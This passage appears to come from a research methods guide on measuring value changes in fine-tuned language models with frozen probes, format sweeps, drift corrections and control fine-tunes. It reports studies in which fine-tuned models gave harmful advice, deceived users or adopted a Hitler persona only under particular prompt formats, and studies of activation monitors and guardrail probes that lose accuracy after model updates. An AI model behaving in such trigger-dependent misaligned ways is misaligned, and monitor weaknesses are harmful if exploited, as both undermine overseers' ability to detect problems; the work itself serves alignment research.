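Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly depend on how the question is asked. They translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages, changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and introduced typos. They asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?", and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as 1 and 2 or Red and Blue. They also put the questions after long records of software repairs. They fitted utilities separately for each variant and found high correlations between the utilities within each group of variants.

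These checks make it less likely that the original utilities were an accident of wording, but they are weak evidence about a fine-tuned model. The researchers tested unmodified models, whose preferences come from training on text in many forms, while the new preferences in the utility-control experiment come from 10,196 questions in a single A/B format. Robustness in the original model can disappear after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the code template used by Dubiński and colleagues, so a robustness check at that stage would not have revealed the sensitivity to format that appeared later.

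A correlation also stays the same if one format doubles the strength of every preference, even though the size of a before-and-after change would differ. All the variants still forced a choice between two options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the situation. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave such neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model pick kayaks more often in forced choices just by settling cases in which it had been indifferent.

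Other work finds less stability. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether models' judgments about items and prices fit a single scale of dollar values. It reports large inconsistencies that depend on the model and the form of the question. Even consistent choices may not predict how a model behaves. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but the paper reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour.

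### Choosing formats for a sweep

A useful sweep includes the format used in fine-tuning, several close variants of it and a few very different formats. Here is a possible sweep for a model fine-tuned on A/B questions.

| Distance | Format | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The exact A/B question from the fine-tuning data | Nothing |
| Near | Options labelled 1 and 2 | Labels |
| Near | "Which of these choices would you select?" | Wording |
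| Near | The same question, with reasoning before the answer | Form of answer |
| Near | The same question after unrelated text | Length and context |
| Distant | The outcome in a plain sentence | The question disappears |
| Distant | A user asks for advice on which outcome to pursue | Task |
| Distant | A task that would bring the outcome about | Stated preference becomes behaviour |

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) includes a pair of prompts that can be used for the fourth row. In one, the model must answer with only "A" or "B". In the other, it must reason first and end with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". The unrelated text in the fifth row is a placebo. If it changes the result as much as a distant format does, the researcher cannot attribute the distant format's effect to its wording.

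Formats meant to be far from the fine-tuning data should give the model a different task, because Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. They also found strong transfer between advice and tutoring, so tasks with different names may still be close. Li and colleagues' distance measure orders the formats more objectively. The researcher averages the original model's activations over the prompts in each format and compares each average with the average over the fine-tuning prompts. This requires no results from the fine-tuned model, so the researcher can't adjust the ordering to fit them.

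But distance works poorly for small changes. Li and colleagues added random tokens to their questions in 200 ways and had another model score the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. Average scores for a single question varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model, and distance predicted almost none of this variation. A single near variant could give a very misleading result, so it is better to use five or ten and report their range.

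A prompt's similarity in meaning to the training prompt also doesn't reliably predict whether it will trigger the trained behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 harmless examples, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models for their name, using the same answer layout as the 90 examples. With no system prompt, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the training prompt, they nearly always did, and they also did so at a substantial rate with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% in some training runs and 90% in others, so testing one fine-tuned model is not enough to establish how a training method's effects depend on the format.

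No finite sweep of formats can rule out every cue. The best source of cues to test is the fine-tuning data, including its system prompts, layouts and recurring phrases. If the data are unavailable, finding that results don't vary across the sweep supports conclusions about little beyond the formats tested.

### Running the sweep on both models

1. Write every test outcome in every format and give both models identical token sequences, read at the same position. Leave the conversation history empty unless it is part of the format.
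2. In formats with two options, pair each outcome with the same reference outcome and average the probe scores over both orders.
3. Fit a separate probe for each format on the original model, freeze it, and check its accuracy on held-out outcomes in that format. The results for Gemma 2 2B show why a probe from another format may not do.
4. Ask both models to choose between pairs of outcomes in every format that permits a choice, again in both orders.
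5. Divide each change in score by the standard deviation of the original model's scores in that format.

Reading the probes for 75 outcomes in eight formats and two orders takes at most 2,400 passes across the two models. Collecting the choices takes more compute, but the scores are hard to interpret without them.

Averaging over orders prevents a change in letter habits from looking like a change in preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that, when GPT-4o lacks a clear preference, it tends to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Fine-tuning on A/B questions could easily alter such a habit. Let L(x,y) be the log-odds of answering "A" when x is option A and y is option B. If these log-odds are the sum of a preference d for x over y and a habit β of answering "A", then

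L(x,y) = d + β and L(y,x) = −d + β

and therefore

d = [L(x,y) − L(y,x)] / 2 and β = [L(x,y) + L(y,x)] / 2

Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 and −0.6 before fine-tuning, and 2.0 and 0.4 afterwards. The preference d is 0.8 both times, but the habit β grows from 0.2 to 1.2. A researcher who used only the first order would report that the preference for x had risen by 1.0.

### Computing the format interaction

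The format interaction is the change in score in one format minus the change in another. For the trained format f₁ and a comparison format f₂, it is

interaction = [s₁(f₁) − s₀(f₁)] − [s₁(f₂) − s₀(f₂)]

where s₀ and s₁ are the original and fine-tuned models' scores for the same outcome.

| Format | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained A/B question | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
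| Plain sentence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Here the interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. It excludes any difference between the formats that already existed in the original model. If the contributions to a score add up, it also excludes everything that fine-tuning changed equally in both formats, including a general change in values, exposure to the outcome and general drift. The remainder is either an effect of the trained format on the probe or a preference that changed only in that format. We can't distinguish between these using the interaction alone.

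The same calculation works for behaviour. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on data containing 20% insecure code, its share of misaligned answers rose by 22.3 percentage points under the code template and by at most 0.4 points on standard questions, so the interaction is at least 21.9 points.

When a study measures many outcomes, the researcher should compute the interaction for each one, reverse the sign for outcomes that fine-tuning was meant to make less attractive, and then average. If the individual interactions have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over 75 outcomes has a standard error of about 0.09. That standard error reflects only the choice of outcomes, and other formats and training runs add further uncertainty.

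The researcher should decide how large an interaction defeats the claim before seeing the fine-tuned model's scores. Setting a minimum for the share of the change that survives works better than a fixed limit on the interaction, because changes of 2.0 and 1.7 differ by the same amount as changes of 0.3 and 0.0, but only the first pair supports a general change in values. For example, a claim of general change could require the change in every distant format to be in the expected direction, have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and be at least half as large as in the trained format. The plain sentence above retains 0.2 of 0.9, or 22%, so the claim would fail. Half is a judgment call, and a researcher who claims only that some change generalizes could set a lower figure.

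The rule should apply to each distant format separately, because one large change can make the average large even when the other changes are small. Formats in which the probe was already inaccurate on the original model aren't evidence either way, because treating a small change there as accurate would exaggerate the interaction.

### When the dependence on format is the finding

If the effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on the question format, we can't claim that the model's values have changed in general. The result may still support a narrower claim that is equally important, and the choices recorded in each format help to determine whether it does.

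| Probe score changes | Choices change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the trained format | Only in the trained format | A conditional preference, or a learned way of answering |
| Only in the trained format | In no format | The format affects the probe but not the preference |
| In all formats | Only in the trained format | General drift, or a change in values too weak to alter other choices |
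| In no format | Only in the trained format | The probe misses the change |

Preferences can actually change with context, even in unmodified models. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" to prompts and found that shifts in probe scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with shifts in the model's choices, for tasks on the subject of the instruction. They also checked whether the wording alone could explain why an evil persona reversed the probe's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks. A probe fitted on a separate text encoder ranked harmless tasks higher with or without the persona, so the reversal probably reflects more than the text of the conversation. This baseline is worth running because the ranking of true and false statements did reverse with the same encoder when a prompt told the model to lie.

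For the first row of the table, the researcher still has to tell whether the model has a conditional preference or a habit confined to the questionnaire. A conditional preference should extend to new outcomes in the trained format and affect more than which letter the model chooses. The code-template results meet this standard for behaviour, because when the template was present, models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to code.

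A control fine-tune in the same format helps rule out the format as the cause. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code rarely gave misaligned answers in either condition, so the classroom wording was not enough to cause the misalignment.

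A conditional finding should be reported with its condition, as in "the fine-tuned model favours this outcome when the prompt contains a code template". How much the finding matters depends on where the condition occurs. A preference that appears only in A/B questions about states of the world will rarely affect a user, but one that appears only in code templates could affect everyone who uses the model as a programming assistant.

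## Separating general drift from changed values

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations on all text, so testing on held-out outcomes and in varied formats doesn't remove general drift. Subtracting the change on held-out outcomes from the change on trained ones removes a shift common to both. But it also removes any change in values that extends to the held-out outcomes, which is usually the change a researcher hopes to find. To estimate drift separately, the researcher needs prompts on which the model's values should have stayed the same, or a second model whose fine-tuning didn't change its values.

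### Traces of narrow fine-tuning in unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues looked for drift in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had been trained on documents asserting a false fact, others on harmful advice or a game of hiding a secret word, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

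These average differences revealed what the models had trained on. One technique converts a difference into the tokens most associated with it, which for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes, which made the same model bring cats into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

An AI agent with these results, allowed to send five prompts to both models, identified the broad training objective for 91% of the models. The best agent without them identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. This standard was lenient, since naming the topic of a false fact was enough. The figures were 30% and 1% under a stricter standard that required specific details.

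An average difference δ of this kind adds w · δ to the score of a value probe with weights w. These traces reflect the training topic, and a model trained to favour kayaks may well carry one that overlaps with a value direction. A random trace would hardly matter, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.016. Drift has to be measured at the token position where the probe reads, because later tokens generally carried less information about the training than the first few.

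Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation h₁ that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the original activation h₀:

h₁ − [δ · (h₁ − h₀) / |δ|²] δ

Replacing the trace's direction increased the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, so the trace was helping there. On general text, it reduced the loss for Qwen and Llama, as expected if the trace is overfitting. For Gemma, the loss on general text rose slightly, but replacing other directions raised it about as much.

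Comparing base models with their chat versions showed little or no readable trace. The one clear exception was Qwen3 1.7B, where seven Chinese tokens at a single position counted as relevant. Broad training can still cause drift, such as the large changes at template tokens described in earlier sections, but it seems not to leave one theme on everything. Researchers who study changes in values mostly use narrow fine-tuning, so they should expect a stronger trace than broad training leaves.

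Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the trace left by fine-tuning. For models trained on 40,000 false-fact documents, adding 4,000 web texts reduced the trace considerably, and after adding 40,000, the agents could no longer reliably identify the objective. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. In models trained on harmful advice, mixing in ordinary chats weakened the trace but left much of the misalignment in place.

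Mixing harmless chats into the fine-tuning data is a sensible precaution because it may reduce drift, but it may also make the change in values depend more on format. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed such chats into insecure code, the resulting misalignment appeared mainly under a code template. The format sweep is therefore still necessary with a mixed dataset.

### Subtracting the change on neutral prompts

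Suppose that drift adds the same vector d to the activation of every prompt, so that h₁(x) = h₀(x) + d. The change in a frozen probe's score, w · [h₁(x) − h₀(x)], is then w · d for every prompt x. The average change on N neutral prompts n₁, …, n_N is also w · d, so the researcher can subtract it:

corrected change(x) = [s₁(x) − s₀(x)] − (1/N) Σᵢ [s₁(nᵢ) − s₀(nᵢ)]

If scores rise by 0.9 on outcomes about animal welfare and by 0.6 on neutral prompts, the corrected change is 0.3. With 100 neutral prompts whose changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate of drift has a standard error of 0.05. The neutral prompts need the same template and reading position as the outcomes, and similar phrasing, so "A shop moves its clock to another wall" would be a better neutral prompt than a paragraph of web text.

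The correction removes too much if fine-tuning changes the model's values so broadly that the change appears even on neutral prompts. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this can happen. The researchers computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. During fine-tuning, they tracked the average activation along each direction on 115 neutral prompts that never mentioned the traits. Using only these seven averages, their monitor recognized checkpoints at which a model gave misaligned answers to more than 6% of test questions, with an AUC of 0.989 on datasets not used to build it. Subtracting the shift on neutral prompts as drift would have removed all of this information.

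The raw shift isn't a reliable measure of changed values either. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on school maths moved the average activation in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, though not as far. Two Llama models had moved equally far along the main axis of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Their patterns across the seven traits differed, which a single value probe can't detect.

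It therefore makes sense to report the change with and without the correction. In the example above, the correction removes 0.6, which could be drift or a general change in values, and neutral prompts can't show which.

### Drift that differs between prompts

Subtraction also fails if drift affects some prompts more than others. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, contains an example. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 40,000 synthetic documents about an AI model with an unusual trait, such as a strong concern for animal welfare, and did this for four traits. They then tested whether the fine-tuned models could still tell real entities, such as Marie Curie, from made-up ones, such as Xelytic Reasoner, that had nothing to do with the documents.

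One test applied frozen truth probes, fitted on statements about other subjects, to sentences such as "E exists in the real world", where E is an entity's name. Another compared the model's probabilities for the two answers to direct questions such as "Is E real or fictional?" The table gives averages over the four traits, and the direct answers cover a sample of the entities.

| Measure | Entities | Original model | Fine-tuned models | Change in points |
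|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being real, frozen probe | Real | 76% | 60% | −16 |
| Probability of being real, frozen probe | Made-up | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Probability of being real, direct answers | Real | 91% | 92% | about 0 |
| Probability of being real, direct answers | Made-up | 6% | 60% | +54 |

Before rounding, the gap between real and made-up entities on the probe fell from 30.0 to 9.7 points. Subtracting a constant can't restore the gap, because that shifts both groups equally.

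The choice of neutral prompts determines which group appears to have changed. The made-up entities could serve as neutral prompts because the training documents don't mention them. Subtracting their rise of 5 points then gives a fall of 21 for real entities, as if the models had begun to doubt that Marie Curie existed. If the real entities are the neutral prompts, they show no change and the made-up ones rise by 21. The direct answers support this second result, and the pattern was the same when the researchers sampled written answers instead of comparing probabilities. This is only a rough calculation, because probabilities don't add up the way raw probe scores do. But it suggests choosing neutral prompts by checking that the model's answers about them haven't changed, instead of assuming that an unrelated topic is safe.

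The frozen probe also became worse at ranking real entities relative to fictional and made-up ones, with its AUC falling from 0.84 to 0.65. A constant shift in the scores would not have changed the AUC. In Llama-3.3-70B, the gap between real and made-up entities shrank about as much, from 28.6 to 11.1 points, but the AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. The same kind of fine-tuning can therefore mainly compress the scores in one model and reorder them in another.

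Some of the damage affected preferences directly. Decisiveness, the average of |2P(x ≻ y) − 1| over all pairs of 500 items, fell from 65.3% to 33.4% in Qwen3-14B. Here P(x ≻ y) is the fitted probability of preferring x to y. A model that is indifferent between all items scores 0%, and one that always makes the same choice for each pair scores 100%. For a single pair, the drop would be like going from an 83–17 split to a 67–33 split.

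A loss of decisiveness can look like a change in particular values. Suppose that all utilities shrink by half around a mean of 0. The utility of a kayak then rises from −1.2 to −0.6, so a researcher who looks only at kayaks will conclude that the model has come to like them more. Comparing kayaks with untargeted outcomes that also started at −1.2 reveals the mistake, because those outcomes rise by the same amount. Subtracting the average change over all outcomes would not remove the kayak's apparent gain, because that average is 0.

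At least part of this damage was not necessary for acquiring the new belief. Nutter and colleagues also trained the adapter on the base model and then added it to the chat model. The resulting model's belief in the documents' invented entities was just as strong as under ordinary fine-tuning, but the probe's gap was 18.6 points instead of 9.7, its AUC was 0.75, and decisiveness was 44.5%.

### Checking the probe on unrelated statements

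Nutter and colleagues also checked whether the frozen truth probes still worked on general factual statements, such as translations and facts about cities. They used a plain prompt and three system-prompt conditions, one of which gave the model the persona of PRISM-4, the invented AI model in the training documents. The table shows the AUCs for Qwen3-14B.

| Model | Plain prompt | No system prompt | Generic system prompt | PRISM-4 prompt |
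|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.975 | 0.966 |
| Animal welfare | 0.984 | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.873 |
| Optimism towards certain users | 0.968 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.863 |
| Self-promotion | 0.985 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.891 |
| Hard-coding test answers | 0.981 | 0.911 | 0.873 | 0.857 |

Fine-tuning lowered the AUC by an average of only 0.02 under the plain prompt, compared with 0.08 to 0.10 in the other three conditions. A researcher who checked the probe only under the plain prompt would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. The Llama model trained to be optimistic, however, had a higher AUC with a generic system prompt (0.958) than under the plain prompt (0.909).

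These AUCs are all far above the 0.65 for real and invented entities. A frozen probe can therefore pass a check on general statements and still give poor results on the content under study, as in Lampinen and colleagues' replayed conversation.

### Features that become active in new contexts

Research with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a few learned features, helps explain why drift is uneven. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders trained on a base model describe the chat model's activations about as well as the base model's. The features stay useful, but the contexts that activate them change. For example, some of the base model's features come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model, and intervening on these features confirmed that they play a part in refusals.

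A value probe can be broken down in the same way. If u_f is the direction of feature f and Δz_f is the change in its activity on a prompt, then the change in score is approximately

w · (h₁ − h₀) ≈ Σ_f (w · u_f) Δz_f

Fine-tuning changes the score through a feature only if the feature's direction overlaps with w and its activity changes. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the score whenever it is active. Fine-tuning increases the share of animal outcomes on which it is active from 10% to 60%, but it is never active on neutral prompts. The average score for animal outcomes rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and subtracting the change on neutral prompts, which is zero, doesn't reduce that rise. The rise may be a real change in values if the feature represents approval, but it is a side effect if the feature represents text that resembles the training documents.

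Checking where the features with the largest contributions are active helps separate general drift from changed values. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures a feature's drift as the change in its average activity and also records the share of examples on which it is active. The share matters because an average of 0.2 could mean an activity of 2 on a tenth of the examples or 0.2 on all of them. The paper also identifies the tokens on which each feature is most active, to separate features for formatting, such as newlines, from features for the content of a problem.

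There may be few features to inspect. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features. But some of the affected features may have no obvious connection to the training. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and found that each also disturbed some unrelated features.

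Chopra's results also show that similar activations don't rule out drift. The cosine between activations before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.96, but in a late layer of the model trained on logical inference, the cosine between the two sets of feature activities was only 0.557. A probe's score can change considerably even when the activations have a cosine of 0.96. If the activation has a length of 100 before and after fine-tuning, it has moved 28 units at right angles to its old direction, while two outcomes may differ by only a few units along w.

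### Training a control model

Researchers can't tell from neutral prompts whether a shift common to all prompts is drift or a general change in values, and neutral prompts may miss drift specific to the outcomes of interest. A control fine-tune handles both problems better, because researchers can measure drift on the outcomes themselves. The procedure for a model fine-tuned on A/B questions is as follows.

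1. Start from the same original model and use the same questions, in the same template and order.
2. Keep the number of steps, batch size, learning rate and adapter size the same, and calculate the loss on the same tokens.
3. Replace the target answers with ones that don't teach the intended preferences.
4. Run the frozen probe on the control model with the same test prompts, and ask the control model for its choices too.
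5. Subtract the control model's change in score from the fine-tuned model's.

If s_F is the fine-tuned model's score for an outcome and s_C the control's, the result is

[s_F(x) − s₀(x)] − [s_C(x) − s₀(x)] = s_F(x) − s_C(x)

The original model drops out of the formula, but the researcher still needs it to fit the probe and to see how far the control has drifted.

The obvious targets are the original model's own choices, since these should leave its preferences alone. However, if the target for each question is the exact probability that the original model gives to A, the control learns almost nothing. With the loss from the utility-control experiment, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of answering A is

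P(A | q) − p

where p is the target. At the start of training P(A | q) equals p, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay where they are. The control would then be nearly identical to the original model and show no drift to subtract.

Using only the original model's preferred letter as the target produces a gradient, but it teaches the model to answer with certainty on questions where its answers used to be split. A better option is to sample several answers per question and use the share of A's as the target. Mazeika and colleagues' targets came from six simulated citizens, so six samples would give targets in the same steps of one sixth. These targets vary around the original probabilities, so they produce a gradient on each question without pushing the model's preferences in a consistent direction.

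Even this control probably changes less than the real fine-tuned model, which has to learn many answers that contradict its old ones. A researcher can get a closer match by shuffling the targets, which means keeping the intended answers but assigning each one to a randomly chosen question. The control then also trains on many answers that contradict its preferences, although the new answers form no consistent ranking.

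Shuffling also weakens the control's preferences, because it trains the control on answers that preferences don't predict. Unless the control memorizes individual questions, it fits this data best by giving every question the average answer, which is an even split if the order of options is balanced. Suppose the original and fine-tuned models both score a decline in poverty 2.0 above a kayak, but the shuffled control scores it only 0.5 above. Subtracting the control's gap from the fine-tuned model's gives 1.5, as if fine-tuning had strengthened a preference that it left unchanged.

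A third version avoids this by shuffling utilities instead of answers. The researcher assigns each outcome the intended utility of another outcome, then generates answers from the shuffled utilities. The control learns a ranking that is arbitrary but as consistent as the intended one.

| Targets for the control | What subtraction removes | What remains mixed with the change in values |
|---|---|---|
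| Sampled answers from the original model | Effects of the prompts and format, and drift from small updates | Drift from learning answers that contradict the old ones |
| Shuffled answers | Effects of the prompts and format, and much of the drift from large updates | The control's loss of its own preferences |
| Answers from shuffled utilities | The same, plus the effect of learning any consistent new ranking | The control's arbitrary new preferences, unless the researcher averages over several shuffles |

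Using the first two versions together as controls is a reasonable compromise. One may have drifted too little, and the other may have lost some of its preferences. If the fine-tuned model's scores for the targeted outcomes rise well above those of both controls, neither problem is likely to explain the result.

The controls are only useful if they have drifted about as much as the fine-tuned model. Researchers can check this by comparing the size of the weight updates and the average shift in activations on neutral prompts. If the control has moved a quarter as far, subtracting its scores will leave most of the drift in place. Multiplying its change in scores by four isn't a reliable fix, because drift may not grow proportionally on every prompt.

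Each version also needs several training runs, because random differences between runs affect all prompts at once. Suppose the average score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. With three runs each of the fine-tuned model and the control, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.16. A difference of 0.3 would be weak evidence, no matter how many prompts the researcher tested.

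### Controls in published experiments

In published experiments, the control model is usually trained on data with different content, not on the same data with the answers shuffled. The standard control in work on emergent misalignment, which Dubiński and colleagues also used, is a model fine-tuned on secure code. It tests whether training on code is enough to cause misalignment.

Nghiem and colleagues used school maths as a harmless comparison for all their datasets. This shows what fine-tuning does in general but doesn't control for differences in topic and format. They also compared more closely matched sets of harmless and dangerous training data. The harmless data caused substantial drift too, but the pattern across the seven traits differed from the one the dangerous data produced.

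Nutter and colleagues built a more careful control for one of their experiments. They continued pretraining the Qwen3-14B base model on a mix of web text and synthetic documents about an AI that cares about animals. For the control, they replaced each synthetic document with web text of the same length. Both models then received the same chat training. On a scale from 0 to 100 for behaviour that favours animal welfare, the model trained on the synthetic documents scored 46 and the control scored 29. Its belief in made-up entities was only 5 points higher than the control's.

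Decisiveness was 16% in the model trained on the documents and 18% in the control, so the documents account for a drop of about 2 points. Without the control, a researcher might have compared the document-trained model only with the released Qwen3-14B, which scored 65.3%, and blamed the documents for a drop of 49 points. Most of the other 47 points presumably reflects the difference between the researchers' short chat training and the developer's own. This control can't remove the effect of exposure to the topic, because its web text wasn't about an AI that cares about animals.

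A model can score well on a benchmark because it has practised the type of task in the test. In 2024 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed training all models on the test task before comparing them. For value probes, a control fine-tune on the original model's own answers similarly gives that model the same practice with the questions as the fine-tuned one.

If a model's developers have published only its weights, an exact control is impossible. Other fine-tuned versions of the same original model can serve as a substitute if their training was similar. For example, a researcher could compare the score change for one of the eleven Llama characters in Gilg and colleagues' study with the average change for the other ten. This would remove both the drift and any change in values that all the characters share.

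## Choosing what to compare: rankings, levels or thresholds

After fine-tuning, a frozen probe can rank prompts almost as well as before, even though its scores have shifted so far that averages and cut-offs no longer mean the same thing. Whether a probe still works after fine-tuning therefore depends on which statistic the researcher computes. Most of the evidence comes from probes that detect harmful requests rather than value probes.

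### One probe, four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos provides the strongest evidence that probes still work after fine-tuning. For each of four base models, Tsatsos fitted a logistic regression (a linear probe for yes-or-no labels) to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, then applied it to two successors of that model without changing the probe's weights or the scaling of the activations. One successor was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All the models received raw text without a chat template, so they processed identical tokens, and the probe read the average activation over the last eight tokens.

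The fitting data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both kinds contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos grouped each type of safe request with its unsafe counterpart, which gave eight groups. For each group, Tsatsos chose the layer and fitted the probe using only the other seven, then tested the probe on that group.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Change on the distilled model | Rotation | Change on the instruction-tuned model | Rotation |
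|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions, each of which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. It has no clear relationship to the change in AUC. On a second set of prompts from OR-Bench, with 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, the change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

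These results don't rule out some loss in probe performance. For the distilled models, the confidence intervals on XSTest allow losses of up to 0.045, and these intervals are too narrow because the eight tests share most of their fitting data. The study also ran the instruction-tuned models on raw text instead of their usual chat format, so it doesn't cover the template tokens, where chat training changes activations most.

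Part of the stability may also come from the wording of the prompts, which is the same for every model. A classifier that used only the text reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and the probes on the base models beat it by only 0.03 to 0.20. A value probe that relied on wording would give stable rankings even if the model's values changed.

### Why a large rotation costs little accuracy

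Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and their means are d′ standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

If the safety direction rotates by an angle θ, and the activations for each group of prompts spread equally in every direction, a frozen probe's separation d′ is multiplied by cos θ. For the distilled Llama model, a refitted probe had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° would reduce d′ to 1.71 and the AUC to about 0.89. The frozen probe's measured AUC was slightly higher, at 0.897.

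The frozen probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation on the four distilled models, more than the 82 to 86% that the angles predict. Part of each rotation is probably at right angles to the probe's weights and so doesn't affect the score.

Comparing the frozen probe's AUC only with its AUC on the base model hides some of the loss, because the examples were easier to separate in the successor models. On the distilled Llama model, the frozen probe's AUC was 0.011 below its base-model AUC but 0.033 below the refitted probe's. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.027 above its base-model AUC but still 0.025 below the refitted probe's.

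Tsatsos also computed 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Under distillation, most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction did. A researcher who finds that a value direction has rotated by 30° should compare it with unrelated directions in the same way before concluding that fine-tuning affected the model's values specifically.

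### When rankings get worse

Other studies report larger losses. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes fitted on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them at the last token of chat-formatted prompts. After fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, the median change in AUC was −0.037. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the 720 combinations of model, probe, adapter, layer and random seed.

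The size of the loss depended heavily on the concept. Drops of at least 0.05 occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes fitted on XSTest, the prompts Tsatsos used. (Both figures include updates that only compress the weights, which did little damage, so the rates for fine-tuning alone must be higher.) Tsatsos may therefore have chosen an unusually robust concept. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that frozen probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC on these prompts after Qwen2.5-3B was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. The three studies differ in their models, training data and ways of reading activations, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

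Refitting a probe shows how much of the information is still linearly readable. Duan found that refitted probes recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found less recovery in a model trained by reinforcement learning on a coding reward. Performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with a frozen probe and to 0.792 with a probe refitted at each checkpoint, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The paper points out that the gap between the two probes doesn't show how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from missing information.

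### What rankings leave out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that fine-tuning, or a change of format, turns every score s into

s′ = a s + c, with a > 0

Every pair of prompts keeps its order, so the AUC and any rank correlation stay the same. The average score m becomes a m + c. The difference between the averages of two groups is multiplied by a, and c cancels. The share of prompts above a fixed threshold T becomes the share that used to be above (T − c)/a, which can be very different from the share that used to be above T.

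Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in the original model, then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated model. The largest increase in the flagged share was from 1.01% to 15.12%, between Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. The AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, fell by only 0.0058. If the scores for harmless prompts were normally distributed, the threshold would lie 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would produce an increase of this size.

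The test covered 18 combinations of model pair and prompt set. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. That drop came after an update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, when the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. Researchers therefore can't assume that drift always pushes scores in the same direction.

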